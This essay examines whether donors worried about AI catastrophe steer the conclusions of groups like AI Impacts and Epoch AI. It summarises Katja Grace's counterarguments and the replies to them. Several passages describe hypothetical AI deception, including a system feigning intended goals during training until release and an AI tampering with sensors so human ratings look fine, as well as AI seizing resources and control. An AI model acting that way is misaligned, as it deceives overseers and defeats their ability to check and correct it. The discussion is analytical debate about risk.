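# Does Safety Funding Dictate Conclusions? AI Research Groups That Doubted Catastrophe

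## The organizations, their funders and the meanings of "skeptical"

Some people who study artificial intelligence fear that systems far more capable than humans could cause a catastrophe, possibly even human extinction. A few wealthy donors share this fear and fund much of the research into whether it is justified. This raises the suspicion that the researchers find what the donors already believe. Two research groups, AI Impacts and Epoch AI, seem to be counterexamples. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), by AI Impacts' lead researcher, Katja Grace, lists many holes in the main argument for expecting catastrophe ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). Researchers at Epoch AI argued that AI would take many years to go from human level to far beyond it, and several of the staff left in 2025 to found Mechanize, an automation startup.

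How much these cases count for depends on how the money reached the people involved and on what, exactly, they doubted.

### AI Impacts and Epoch AI

Katja Grace and Paul Christiano started AI Impacts in 2014. It grew out of an experiment in ranking charitable causes by structured argument. The founders turned to AI when they noticed how little anyone had written about the risk, although many decisions, including their own, depended on it. AI Impacts has since run a large survey of machine learning researchers and studied sudden jumps in past technology. It also studies how fast AI will improve near human level and whether such AI will tend to pursue particular goals. Its intended readers include philanthropists who fund AI research, so its funders are in part paying for advice.

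Grace is now the only researcher on AI Impacts' staff list. Although she published a list of holes in the argument for AI catastrophe, she works from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, whose co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that building superintelligence would kill everyone. AI Impacts names Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and private donors as supporters, with earlier money from bodies such as the Future of Life Institute. The EA Forum's *AI Impacts (Organisation)*, a page on the discussion site of the effective altruism movement (people who try to work out which giving does the most good), puts the group's receipts from four such funders at over $950,000 by July 2022, the month before Grace published her list.

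Epoch AI began in 2021 as a group of volunteers who collected data on machine learning models. According to Epoch's *Making sense of AI*, the success of their 2022 paper on training compute, the amount of calculation used to make a model, led them to set up an organization in April 2022. The summary of its report for that year mentions one grant, $1.96 million from Open Philanthropy. At the time, Epoch hoped to "enable better governance" of the economic transition that advanced AI might bring. Today it keeps databases on models, chips and data centers, tests new models, and forecasts AI's economic effects. It also built FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that OpenAI commissioned.

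Epoch AI takes no position on whether AI progress is good, so its researchers' opinions about the danger are their own. Its director, Jaime Sevilla, wrote in *What is Epoch?* (2025) that the staff disagree about this, and former employees' careers reflect that disagreement. Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder, left to start Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behavior such as scheming. Another co-founder, Tamay Besiroglu, left with three colleagues to start Mechanize.

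Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) as its biggest donor, with nearly $48 million in grants since 2022. The Survival and Flourishing Fund and Jaan Tallinn, who supplies much of that fund's money, gave smaller sums. Epoch also does paid work for governments and AI companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. When it chooses partners, it asks whether it will keep full editorial independence. That is a good rule, but on its own it is weak evidence of independence, since a group under pressure from its donors would also have reason to publish it.

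### The funders

Coefficient Giving is the largest grantmaker that funds AI research out of fear of a catastrophe. It was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, and earlier grants carry that name. Its staff investigate possible grants and recommend them to donors, who supply the money. Most of it has come from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, through their foundation, Good Ventures. When Coefficient Giving (2025) announced its new name, it had helped the couple give away more than $4 billion. Other donors accounted for over $100 million in 2024 and more than twice that in 2025. Much of the money goes to causes unrelated to AI, such as malaria vaccines, reducing lead poisoning and improving the treatment of farm animals.

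The funder has listed AI safety among its causes since 2015, partly for economic reasons. A company that advances AI reaps the rewards itself and soon, while the risks are uncertain, distant and borne mostly by other people. Competing companies therefore spend too little on safety, and philanthropy can make up some of the difference. Some of the staff are also personally worried. George Rosenfeld, a deputy director, wrote to his family and friends in April 2026 to explain why the current path of AI troubled him, and his employer later published the letter as *A Personal Letter from George Rosenfeld on Transformative AI* (2026).

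Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, first came to fear that superhuman AI might destroy humanity because of his early investment in the AI company DeepMind, Fortune (2020) reported. He went on to co-found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. Much of his giving goes through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which started in 2019 with about $2 million that came from him through another charity. The fund is a "virtual fund" that collects applications, has independent assessors judge them, and helps donors decide where to send their money.

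Each assessor, or "recommender", draws up a function for every applicant showing how much good each further dollar would do. The donor draws up similar functions showing how far to defer to each recommender. Software then simulates many ways of delegating the money to produce the grant amounts. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) describes a round with twelve recommenders and Tallinn as the only donor. Six recommenders sat on a main track and three each on tracks for "fairness" and "freedom", and Tallinn could adjust the final amounts.

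The Survival and Flourishing Fund allocated $34.33 million in 2025, about $29 million of it to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). Its main 2026 round came to $63.64 million, and Moskovitz now gives through the fund alongside Tallinn. In that round, both men gave AI Impacts and Epoch AI general support, which isn't tied to a single project. A grantee funded through both Coefficient Giving and the fund may therefore be receiving Moskovitz's money twice.

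The FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched the Future Fund in 2022 to improve humanity's long-term prospects. The safe development of AI was one of the fund's main interests. It planned to give away at least $100 million that year and said it could manage up to $1 billion. Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022) reported that the fund's staff resigned together when FTX collapsed in November, and said in an open letter that they regretted the fund would probably fail to honor many grants it had promised. AI Impacts was one of the fund's grantees.

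### The basic AI risk case

The argument that Grace picked holes in is her own reconstruction, which she put together from her reading and from many conversations with people who worry about AI. By "superhuman" she means somewhat more capable than the most capable human. The case has three steps:

1. Any given superhuman AI system will probably be goal-directed, which means roughly that it will act to bring about some states of the world over others. Such systems are worth money, training may produce them by accident, and a system with inconsistent goals may come under pressure to make them consistent.
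2. Its goals will probably be bad for humans, to the point where the outcome it wants is about as bad as an empty universe. Nobody has a dependable way to specify human values or to give a system a chosen goal, and a great many goals give a powerful system reason to seize resources.
3. Such systems will then take control of the future from humans, either rapidly or by slowly piling up power.

Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart restated the case in 2024 in AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents*. They added the assumption that nobody makes a special effort to prevent the disaster, which makes the conclusion a claim about what happens by default. They call the argument "suggestive but not watertight" and give its conclusion a "non-negligible" probability. They list Christiano, the other founder of AI Impacts, among the people who probably endorse the argument.

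Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human level. A takeoff is slow if it takes many years and fast if it takes months or less. An intelligence explosion is a fast takeoff caused by AI improving AI. The basic case does not require an explosion, because its last step also allows for AI systems that gain control gradually.

### What "skeptical" can mean

People use the word "skeptic" for at least five positions on AI catastrophe, which have very different implications for a donor who gives out of fear of it.

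- Catastrophe is very unlikely. If this is right, most of the reason for funding AI safety goes away.
- Catastrophe is possible but nowhere near certain. Only people who think disaster almost inevitable need to object. A donor can believe this and still give generously, since a modest chance of extinction is plenty to worry about.
- One argument for catastrophe has a gap. The gap may be fillable, and other arguments may do without the faulty premise.
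- Progress will be slow, or the takeoff will. These are separate forecasts, one about when human-level AI arrives and one about how long the next stretch takes. Someone could expect human-level AI soon and a takeoff over decades.
- The benefits of moving fast outweigh the risk. This is a weighing of goods against harms, and a person can reach it while admitting that the risk is substantial.

Grace is skeptical in some of these senses but not others. She lists gaps in every step of the basic case, but warns at the start that a gap is "not necessarily unfillable" and that she may even expect someone to fill a given one. She concludes that existential risk from AI is "a reasonable concern", though she does not see how anyone could find it overwhelmingly likely. She does not hold that catastrophe is very unlikely. She also knows of no strong reason to expect very fast growth in AI's abilities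 around human level. None of this commits her to the view that the world should hurry. A reader who learns only that a safety-funded researcher published "counterarguments to AI risk" could easily think she has much stronger doubts than she does.

Someone can also be skeptical of a fast takeoff without being skeptical of the danger. An economist might expect a takeoff over thirty years, accept all three steps of the basic case, and conclude that humans will lose control slowly.

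### Dictation and selection

Funders could influence published research in two ways. The first is dictation, in which a funder steers a grantee's conclusions through instructions or threats to withdraw money. It is harder to classify a researcher who softens a conclusion because she expects a threat the funder hasn't made, though the effect on what she publishes is much the same. The second is selection, in which a funder shapes the literature by choosing which people and questions to fund, without influencing what anyone concludes. If a donor funds ten researchers who already think AI is dangerous and turns down ten who don't, the published work will lean toward the view that AI is dangerous, even if all twenty are honest.

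Coefficient Giving openly selects by topic. A recruitment post for the organization, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, tells applicants that they would probably move more than $30 million in their first year, and that the money would pay people to work on "projects we think will address catastrophic risks from AI". Every grantmaker with a purpose does something similar. This is not the same as choosing people for their opinions, but it can easily become that, because people who think a danger is imaginary seldom apply to work on it.

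A funder would find it harder to dictate conclusions through some of these channels than through others. The Survival and Flourishing Fund regularly changes its assessors and lets them back applicants outside the donors' priorities, so a grantee could hardly know whose opinions to flatter. But the donor decides how far to trust each assessor, and in 2024 Tallinn could also change the amounts at the end.

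If funders dictated conclusions, grantees would rarely publish doubts about the reason for their grant. Those who did would lose their funding afterwards, or would speak up only once they had another income. If funders only chose whom to fund, some grantees would dissent openly and keep their grants, but few grantees would have thought catastrophe very unlikely to begin with. That scarcity is hard to measure, because people who never got a grant may never have written a skeptical paper.

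## Three readings of the cases

Grace's list and the departures from Epoch AI have led people to three views of safety funding. Some think the donors leave researchers free to conclude what they like. Others think that a few rich donors bias the whole field by choosing whom to fund, and that a few doubters change little. Some of the people who fear AI most think the researchers let the donors down by taking safety money and then setting out to speed AI up.

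### The money leaves conclusions free

A donor who plans to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a danger has good reason to check whether the danger is real. Forecasters who always confirm the donor's fears don't help, because the donor could have guessed their answer without paying. So a funder that wants information should accept unwelcome findings and perhaps even look for them, and this argument for independence holds whether or not anyone involved has good character.

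Epoch AI offers roughly what such a donor would want. It is neutral on AI progress, including when it chooses projects. According to Epoch AI's *Funders*, some of its projects may speed AI up and others may slow it down, and it picks them for what they teach the public. It doesn't lobby or recommend policies. If a government wanted to regulate every model trained with more than a certain amount of compute, Epoch AI might estimate how many developers the rule would cover. It might also point out that the government must raise the threshold to keep that number small, but it would not advise the government to do so.

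Better evidence comes from Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director. In April 2025, in an argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, he wrote that he had co-founded the group to get more evidence about AI and its risks, and that he had grown more skeptical of the risk as he learned more. On balance he wanted AI to develop faster, but he thought the disagreement among his staff helped the group work out what would happen.

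Sevilla also pointed out that people he disagrees with rely on Epoch's work. He named *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI improves so fast that humans may lose control of it, and *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays predicting an intelligence explosion within years. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote the essays, gave Epoch $200,000 in January 2025 to try out a new benchmark.

The head of a group funded mostly by Open Philanthropy publicly changed his mind in the direction the funder would presumably like least, and he kept his job. Coefficient Giving's own chief executive, Alexander Berger, was also a bit skeptical of the interest in AI risk when he joined to research global public health, as Smith (2026) reported in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*.

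This evidence is weak because Epoch AI's neutrality gives its funder little to object to. People who fear AI can use its databases and forecasts as easily as people who don't, and Open Philanthropy could value the databases while ignoring the director's opinions. A grantee really tests a funder's tolerance only by publishing work that weakens the reason for the grant. The closest Epoch AI has come to that is its researchers' case for a slow takeoff.

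Sevilla was also in an unusually strong position because he was a founder and the director of Epoch AI, which by April 2025 had done paid work for OpenAI. A junior researcher who may soon need a job at another safety-funded group has more to lose by saying the same thing.

It is also hard to say when Sevilla changed his mind. He wrote that he had tried to be open about his views, but that they shifted often and announcing every change took time. In January 2025 he publicly called slowing AI down a mistake, at about the time the public learned that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath. The timing would look the same whether researchers spoke up only after finding another source of income or Sevilla had simply learned more.

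### Funders shape the field without giving orders

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies tech culture, has spent years mapping the groups that warn of AI catastrophe and tracing their money. Her map has hundreds of entries. Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* that in November 2025 Weiss-Blatt put the total at more than $1 billion, much of it from a small circle of donors that included Moskovitz, Tallinn, Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Weiss-Blatt doesn't consider these groups a grassroots movement: "It's a top down one." Her October 2026 investigation is titled *Nearly $3 Billion: Mapping the Money Behind the AI Existential Risk Ecosystem*.

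That total combines very different kinds of spending, so it doesn't measure funding for a single message. The largest part comes from Coefficient Giving, whose *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) lists commitments of $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and over $1 billion expected for 2026. Grantees may not yet have spent the committed money. The sums cover technical research, security and "fieldbuilding", which means roughly drawing people into AI safety and training them. The same "ecosystem" can include an engineer who tests whether a model will lie, a campaigner who wants a moratorium on such models, and a forecasting group whose director wants AI to come sooner.

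AI safety research has few donors. A researcher who falls out with Coefficient Giving can apply to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Moskovitz now also funds, but has few other options after that.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on AI, drew a much stronger conclusion from Weiss-Blatt's earlier work. In November 2025 he wrote that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of wealthy donors had manufactured Americans' distrust of AI. He cited polling in which 83% of Chinese respondents and 39% of Americans thought AI's benefits outweigh its harms, and he blamed the gap on "propaganda money". But the polling can't separate the effect of donors' money from the many other differences between the two countries, including how freely their newspapers can criticize a technology the government favors.

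Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and job loss, which are not the fears that the billionaires talk about. If the donors paid to shape American public opinion, most of the public did not adopt their concerns. Sacks's theory also doesn't easily explain the funding of AI Impacts, because a donor who wants propaganda has no reason to pay someone to list its weaknesses.

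David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, offers a version that better accounts for the puzzle. *Epistemics* (2023), the first post in his series on how effective altruists form their beliefs, describes several distortions that donors' money produces. The money buys prestige, for instance by funding research institutes at Oxford and Cambridge and symposia at machine learning conferences, which makes a movement whose ideas developed on blogs and forums look more established than it is. It also leads scholars who would rather study something else to take well-funded research posts on existential risk, because those are the posts available.

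Finally, Thorstad thinks the money skews opinions. Some scholars flatter their funders, but the skew would appear even if none did, because funders "seek out and reward work that resonates with them". Suppose a grantmaker reads two equally careful papers, finds one more convincing because she already half believes it, and renews that author's grant. She hasn't threatened anyone, and both authors wrote what they believe, but after ten years of such decisions the literature favors her view.

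In an October 2025 interview with Jacob Haimes for the podcast *Into AI Safety*, Thorstad also argued that "AI safety" ought to include dangers such as militarized AI or the theft of information by foreign governments. He thinks donors have narrowed the term to existential risk, and that researchers who work on anything else find it harder to get money and attention. If he is right, it matters little whether a grantee doubts one of the arguments, because even a critical essay like Grace's list is about the donors' topic.

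Thorstad also criticizes how effective altruists publish their work. They often circulate it as blog posts, forum discussions and reports that foundations commission. When anyone reviews it, the reviewers often share the movement's outlook and have no power to reject it. Because the writers tend to cite one another, a small group's views can look like a consensus. Open Philanthropy did commission academic reviews of some of its better-known reports, but Thorstad says that some of the reviewers were unenthusiastic and that the funder didn't always act on the reviews. The complaint applies to the doubters too, since no journal referee checked Grace's counterarguments before she published them.

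The most direct evidence of pressure comes from Luke Kemp and Carla Zoe Cremer, who published a paper in 2021 criticizing the methods of research on existential risk. They wrote afterwards that some colleagues, often senior ones, had tried to stop them, largely out of fear that the paper would offend important funders such as Open Philanthropy. Kemp and Cremer did not know whether the fear was justified, and they didn't report a threat from any funder. This case falls between dictation and selection, because people enforced what they imagined the donors wanted. William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, replied publicly with sympathy and offered to help fund more criticism.

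Adelstein's answer to this argument is that rich people's belief in a danger "isn't an argument against it". That is true, but it doesn't address Weiss-Blatt and Thorstad's concern. If the same few donors paid for most of a hundred papers warning of catastrophe, the number of papers is weaker evidence than it seems.

Thorstad's own career is a better reply. In 2020 he took a job at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, where part of his work was on longtermism, the view that improving the far future should be a major moral priority. He told Haimes that it was "mostly a job" at first. *David Thorstad CV* lists, among his fellowships and grants, one for effective altruism infrastructure. He later wrote papers against longtermism and against the idea that AI will improve itself explosively. The money did pull him toward the topic, as he says money does, but he then reached conclusions that the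 movement disliked.

Thorstad's case is less comforting given who pays for his criticism now. On Manifund, a website where donors choose projects to support, he asked for $1,000 to keep his blog, *Reflective Altruism*, running for two years. He warned donors that if they believed near-term existential risk was very high, they might rank him "among the worst people ever born". His other funding at the time came from the Templeton Foundation, for unrelated work.

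Thorstad has also described a reason for the shortage of skeptical papers that is unrelated to safety donors. Leading journals often reject his critiques because editors or referees think the ideas he criticizes are too poor to deserve a reply. An editor at the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* rejected one paper, worrying that a takedown "could lend legitimacy" to its targets. Many of the academics best placed to criticize the catastrophe arguments consider the work beneath them. Someone surveying the literature would miss these people and might wrongly attribute their silence to funders.

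Haimes estimated that about $180 million went to AI safety in 2024, while private investors put $150 billion into AI companies, more than 800 times as much. If money influences opinion, most of it favored building AI. Safety donors could still have influenced research on extinction, because investors mostly don't fund it. But Sacks left out the private investment, and it should trouble anyone who thinks that only safety money corrupts.

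### The researchers let the funders down

In April 2025, Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, all from Epoch AI, announced Mechanize, which aims to automate all work. Many people who had thought of Epoch as an ally were dismayed. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, told Besiroglu on X, "You are a traitor," according to *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025). Another user saw the news as near-confirmation that Epoch's research had been contributing to the development of the most advanced AI.

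Chris Leong, a frequent writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, put the complaint more carefully. On *Chris Leong's Quick takes* (begun in 2019), a running page of short posts, he called the departures "a massive burning of the commons", meaning a loss of shared trust. A forecasting group funded out of fear of AI needs some staff who don't share the fear, as a check on everyone else's bias. It also needs outsiders to share information freely with its staff. Both depend on the doubters not using what they learn to profit from speeding up AI. Now that three people from one group have left to found a company that does this, employers will be warier of the next doubter and outsiders will tell that person less, even if that person never meant to start a company.

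Leong thought Epoch would probably find it harder to raise money because, although its research was still of high quality, the argument that funding it made the world safer had become much weaker. But Coefficient Giving made its largest grant to Epoch AI in October 2026. Leong also thought employers should consider not only who can do the work best but also whether they want that person to have more power, since a job empowers whoever gets it. Someone "diligent, honest, wise and responsible" might still deserve the job while holding the opposite views.

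Derek Shiller, replying to Leong, raised a problem with incentives. Researchers who conclude that AI is safe and valuable can find well-paid opportunities that depend on their continuing to think so, while pessimists have fewer such opportunities. Shiller called this imbalance "epistemically toxic", even when the optimists are honest and mean well.

In the Forum's main thread on Mechanize, one commenter asked whether Epoch might owe its donors money. In February 2023 Epoch had been raising funds to last until September 2025, so it could have described itself honestly then and still have spent the money after its outlook had changed. The commenter suggested that if the donors would not have paid so far ahead had they foreseen the change, Epoch might have a duty to return what was left or pass it to another group. By the same logic, a progressive campaign group that drifts toward the center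 shouldn't spend progressives' donations on its new politics. But the commenter granted that Epoch had changed less than that, and that its donors had arguably got the forecasts they paid for.

Someone else asked whether 80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity, should then refund its donors because it decided to focus on AI. The comparison is imperfect, because its main funder may have welcomed the change. But a duty to refund would have to apply to groups that become more worried about AI as well as groups that become less worried, and the people who were angry with Epoch might not accept that.

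Epoch's defenders answered the charge of betrayal by saying that it had never called itself a safety group. When it introduced itself in 2022, Epoch described its work as investigating trends in machine learning and forecasting "transformative" AI, meaning AI that could change society as much as the industrial revolution did. People can want those forecasts for many reasons. The critics also had a fair point. Epoch posted that introduction on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked for donations there in early 2023, and was still recruiting there in December 2024. Readers there could easily assume that Epoch shared their fears, and it didn't warn them in its posts that it might not.

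The founders' own record is harder to dispute. Barnett had publicly argued against slowing AI down for at least two and a half years, often at length and often on the same Forum, so it makes little sense to call him a traitor to that cause. If the funders cared about the opinions of Epoch's staff, they could have asked them or read Barnett's posts.

Barnett also denied misusing anyone's money. He wrote that he had never used funds earmarked for slowing AI to speed it up, that Mechanize had its own funding, and that it did not plan to "meaningfully" use benchmarks or data from his earlier jobs. Critics thought the word "meaningfully" left him a lot of room to use them. One critic proposed a more modest duty, based on the idea that people who take substantial support from one side of a dispute often accept that they shouldn't work for the other side for a while. That critic would probably have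 cleared Barnett even under this rule.

Leong suspected that Mechanize's founders had really started the company so soon to cash in on the AI boom. Ryan Greenblatt called this a strawman, though he doubted that Mechanize was the best choice even by its founders' own standards. Barnett had given a different reason, that faster AI would bring large medical and economic benefits to people alive now without predictably causing greater harm later. Leong replied that money can distort people's judgment while they sincerely believe they acted for other reasons, but admitted having no way of knowing whether it had done so here. Thorstad has the same suspicion about researchers who live on safety grants, except that their money would push them in the opposite direction. Anyone who accepts the suspicion in one case should take it seriously in the other.

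If funders adopted the proposed remedies and paid only groups that hire for shared values, people who doubt the danger would lose their jobs or never get them. Weiss-Blatt and Thorstad would then have much better evidence than they have now. The forecasts would also get worse. As one of Leong's critics argued, a group that hires only people who expect human-level AI soon will produce forecasts that repeat what it believed when it was hiring.

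To avoid this, Leong proposed that groups let their staff believe whatever they like but hold them to rules of conduct, such as not leaving to found a company that speeds up AI. Journalists who disagree about politics accept a similar rule against taking bribes from the people they cover, but hardly anyone thinks bribes are good for the world, while some people think faster AI is. Those people would refuse the rule and work elsewhere, so it would also filter opinions, if less strictly. Leong conceded this risk. A rule strict enough to have prevented Mechanize would probably have kept Barnett out of Epoch.

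The alternative is to accept that hiring people who disagree will occasionally lead to a startup like Mechanize. One Forum commenter saw the episode as a trade between parties whose values partly overlap, in which the funders got good research and the researchers got skills and a reputation. That seems about right for the research, though it will not satisfy a donor who thinks the startup has raised the chance of human extinction.

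In February 2026 Leong tried another approach and suggested that someone fund a competitor to Epoch, with staff the field could trust with sensitive findings about where AI is heading. Leong still went to Epoch first for many questions but trusted its more subjective work less. An Epoch researcher welcomed the idea and listed several groups that already did overlapping work. Funding a second group is better than putting conditions on the first because it doesn't silence anyone. But the effect would be much the same if funders then moved the first group's money to the second because they preferred the second group's opinions.

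### Where the three views part

Arguments about motives tend to go unresolved because nobody can verify a motive. But the three views also imply different things about the public record.

One test is how skeptical the work was. If donors let researchers reach their own conclusions, at least a few grantees should have concluded that catastrophe is very unlikely. If the skeptics all went no further than finding a gap in an argument or predicting a slower takeoff, that would point to selection. The dates also matter, because the donors have a serious grievance only if researchers told them one thing and believed another. Barnett's essays against slowing AI count in his favor because he published them before he left.

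Another question is whether groups lost funding after they dissented. Steady or growing grants after a skeptical paper would rule out the crudest charges against funders, but Thorstad could accept that evidence, because a funder that chooses grantees who share its views seldom needs to punish one. Cuts after the launch of Mechanize would be hard to interpret, since a funder might object to the company but not to the opinions.

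Dissent can also damage people's standing with their peers. Barnett had been a vocal skeptic for years, but he complained of the "traitor" label only after he had started a company. When Sevilla, who stayed at Epoch, wrote that faster AI might arrive in time to help his older relatives, some commenters accused him of abandoning the movement's ideal of equal concern for everyone. One commenter said nobody would have objected to him loving his family if he had held different views about the risk. A researcher in a less secure position than Sevilla might have read that thread and decided to keep quiet.

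Other sources of money matter too. A skeptic whose only income is a safety grant is good evidence that the grant leaves people free to reach their own conclusions. A skeptic with AI companies as clients or investors is weaker evidence, for Shiller's reason. Epoch AI falls in between. It does paid work for AI companies and says it keeps part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks so that it will have more money if AI becomes very important. The donors' money is also getting harder to classify. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the next wave of giving, perhaps $40 billion a year, depends on the stock market listings of two AI companies. Donors who made their fortunes that way may sincerely worry about AI and still have little interest in research that concludes AI development should stop.

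Finally, two well-known groups show that funded researchers can dissent, but it is hard to tell how common this is because few of the unfunded experts one would compare them with have published on catastrophic risk. If Thorstad's editors are typical, some of those experts don't think the subject is worth a paper.

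## What AI Impacts' counterarguments claimed

Grace's list is the best-known example of a safety-funded group doubting the case for catastrophe. She meant it as a working draft. She was preparing pages for AI Impacts that would set arguments for AI risk next to counterarguments, and she wanted to try her own objections on readers first. She dated the post 31 August 2022, and it came out on 14 October. She listed the objections that had occurred to her and left reading other people's for later.

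Of the sixteen objections, two concern whether superhuman AI will be goal-directed, four whether its goals will be bad, and nine whether it could overpower humanity. The last applies to the argument as a whole. After each one, Grace describes what the world might look like if that gap in the argument matters. For instance, if humans are already close to the best possible performance in many fields, she expects better advertising to meet better resistance, brilliant AI prosecutors to face brilliant AI defenders, and science to have a short golden age before slowing down again. These sketches make the objections easier to check, because readers can compare them with what AI systems later do.

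Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein, two AI safety researchers, published *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* (2022) five days after her post. They were glad she had written it, because its points seemed to resonate with many people. But they thought that other writers had already dealt with most of the gaps she saw in the case for AI x-risk, or that stating the case slightly differently would remove them.

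One response to Grace's counterarguments restated the case for AI risk in two ways. It defined a system as goal-directed if the system fairly reliably achieves some objective, regardless of its internal workings. It also dropped Grace's definition of superhuman AI as somewhat more capable than the most capable human, and argued instead that people will keep building more capable systems until some can disempower humanity. The reasons it gave were that people want things that are very hard to achieve, such as preventing all diseases, and that competition makes easier goals harder. For example, winning an election becomes harder once the other side has a powerful AI placing its ads.

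Jenner and Treutlein concluded that a catastrophe will probably happen eventually unless there are big advances in alignment, the work of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend. Some of Grace's objections fail against this long-run claim only because she aimed them at AI slightly smarter than people.

### Machines that pursue goals without maximizing

The basic case requires AI to be goal-directed in a dangerous way, and the clearest example is a utility maximizer. A utility function scores every possible outcome, and a maximizer always takes the action it expects to score highest. For many such functions, more resources always help, so the maximizer has a reason to control everything it can. Grace imagines one person who wants all things to be red and another who wants all things to be cubes. Both could be satisfied by making everything a red cube, but they become rivals if there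 isn't enough energy for both projects.

Grace objects that "goal-directed" can also describe agents much weaker than perfect maximizers. Perfect maximization would take more computation than any physical system can perform, so every real agent, humans included, is at best a "pseudo-agent". A thermostat barely qualifies. A cleverer thermostat might also open and close the windows, and one close to a true maximizer might renovate the house, fund research and build a mining empire to keep the room at 68 degrees. A "weak pseudo-agent" makes some outcome much more likely without looking for new ways to bring it about. Grace's example is a household robot that follows a huge number of fixed rules, such as "if in the hallway, move north". It could keep a house tidy for years without becoming more single-minded about tidiness, because none of its rules make it think about improving itself.

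Buyers may well prefer AI with limited agency. People want to hand over a goal and leave the planning to the AI, so they want it to have some agency. But the basic case assumes that a maximizer with slightly wrong goals does terrible things. If so, less powerful versions should do smaller unwelcome things to their owners, who will stop buying them. In her 2023 talk *Will AI end everything*, Grace compared this to hiring a wedding planner. The couple want someone to pick the flowers and music, not to repair the family's quarrels to make the seating easier.

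A system might still make itself more consistent, since inconsistent preferences waste effort. Grace agrees that this pressure exists but doubts that it always makes a system more consistent. Suppose a system prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes ranks oranges above pears and sometimes below them, so it decides to value them equally. Its preferences are still circular. She suspects that most repairs would work better than this one, but says she doesn't know.

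Jenner and Treutlein replied that it depends on how hard the objective is. A weak pseudo-agent can drive a car from one place to another. But if nobody knows how to reach the objective, any system that reliably reaches it must, almost by definition, find new and strange methods. They expect most of these methods to include steps like acquiring resources or manipulating people.

Jenner and Treutlein are right that a list of fixed rules will not cure diseases that nobody knows how to cure. Their next step is much weaker, because an AI could find a drug by a method no chemist would have thought of without needing any power outside the laboratory. They pointed to the side effects that AI systems already show in training, which they expect to become more dangerous as the systems improve. They admitted that they had only "fuzzy intuitions" that the objectives that would make the world permanently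 safe are hard enough to be dangerous.

Their answer about buyers is better. They agreed that people won't knowingly build AI that leads to disaster, but said developers might fail to notice a slow decline, or might use methods that work well up to some level of ability and then suddenly fail. The market pressure Grace describes protects people only if small harms come before the big one and someone connects the two.

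### Human values and human faces

The second step of the basic case is that an AI's goals will probably be disastrous for humans. Grace accepts that training will never copy human values perfectly, but asks how close an AI's values need to be. People's values differ, and even one person might reach different conclusions depending on how a long period of reflection went. If an AI's values differ from yours about as much as your neighbor's do, a future under the AI should be about as good for you as one under your neighbor.

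She then argues that the error may be small. Eliezer Yudkowsky had claimed that human value is "fragile" because leaving out a single component could ruin everything. If a designer forgot boredom, the AI's ideal future might be one perfect moment repeated forever. Grace replies that you could call human faces fragile in the same way, since a face without a nose looks very wrong, but that machine learning doesn't make that kind of mistake. She shows eight AI-generated faces, with "no cherry-picking", and notes that such faces almost never have anything grossly wrong with them. A child drawing from memory may forget the nose, and a person writing down human values from memory may forget boredom, but a system that learns from a great many examples is unlikely to do either.

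She made an exception for a system that understands it is in training and pretends to have the intended goals until its developers release it, because the examples wouldn't constrain its real goals at all. In the 2023 talk she called this an important argument that she didn't understand very well.

Jenner and Treutlein agreed that some small errors are harmless. Let U(s) be the score that human values give to a state of the world s, and V(s) the score under the values the AI learned. Suppose the two never differ by more than ε. If the AI brings about the state it scores highest, a, and the best state for humans is b, then U(a) ≥ V(a) − ε ≥ V(b) − ε ≥ U(b) − 2ε, so the result is at most 2ε worse than the best humans could have had.

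The errors they fear don't satisfy that condition. An AI might learn values that match human ones in every ordinary situation and are completely wrong in a few. For example, it could interfere with the sensors people use to check on the world, so that everything looks fine when it isn't. People who rate what they see will give this outcome a high score, and so will a system that has learned to predict human ratings perfectly. More data wouldn't help, because the ratings themselves are wrong.

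AI Impacts made a similar point about faces. An image generator produces samples like the ones it trained on. There are no samples of better-than-human results, so the obvious method is to search for whatever scores highest with a model trained to judge results. If you do this with a face detector, the image that scores highest isn't a face.

The best part of Grace's reply is her argument that AI can learn what people value, which she supports with good reasons. But training might still reward AI for what people approve of, which differs most from what they value where people can't check. Her argument holds up better for AI that imitates people than for AI whose developers push it to achieve things no person has done.

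### Power comes from society

Nine objections concern the last step, in which AI takes control. Introductions to AI risk often say that humans dominate other animals because they are more intelligent, so something more intelligent will dominate humans. Grace thinks this misidentifies where human power comes from. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in modern America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans. Grace attributes the difference to shared, accumulated knowledge and to the money, institutions and communications that let strangers cooperate, and she adds that geniuses alive today live much like their less clever neighbors.

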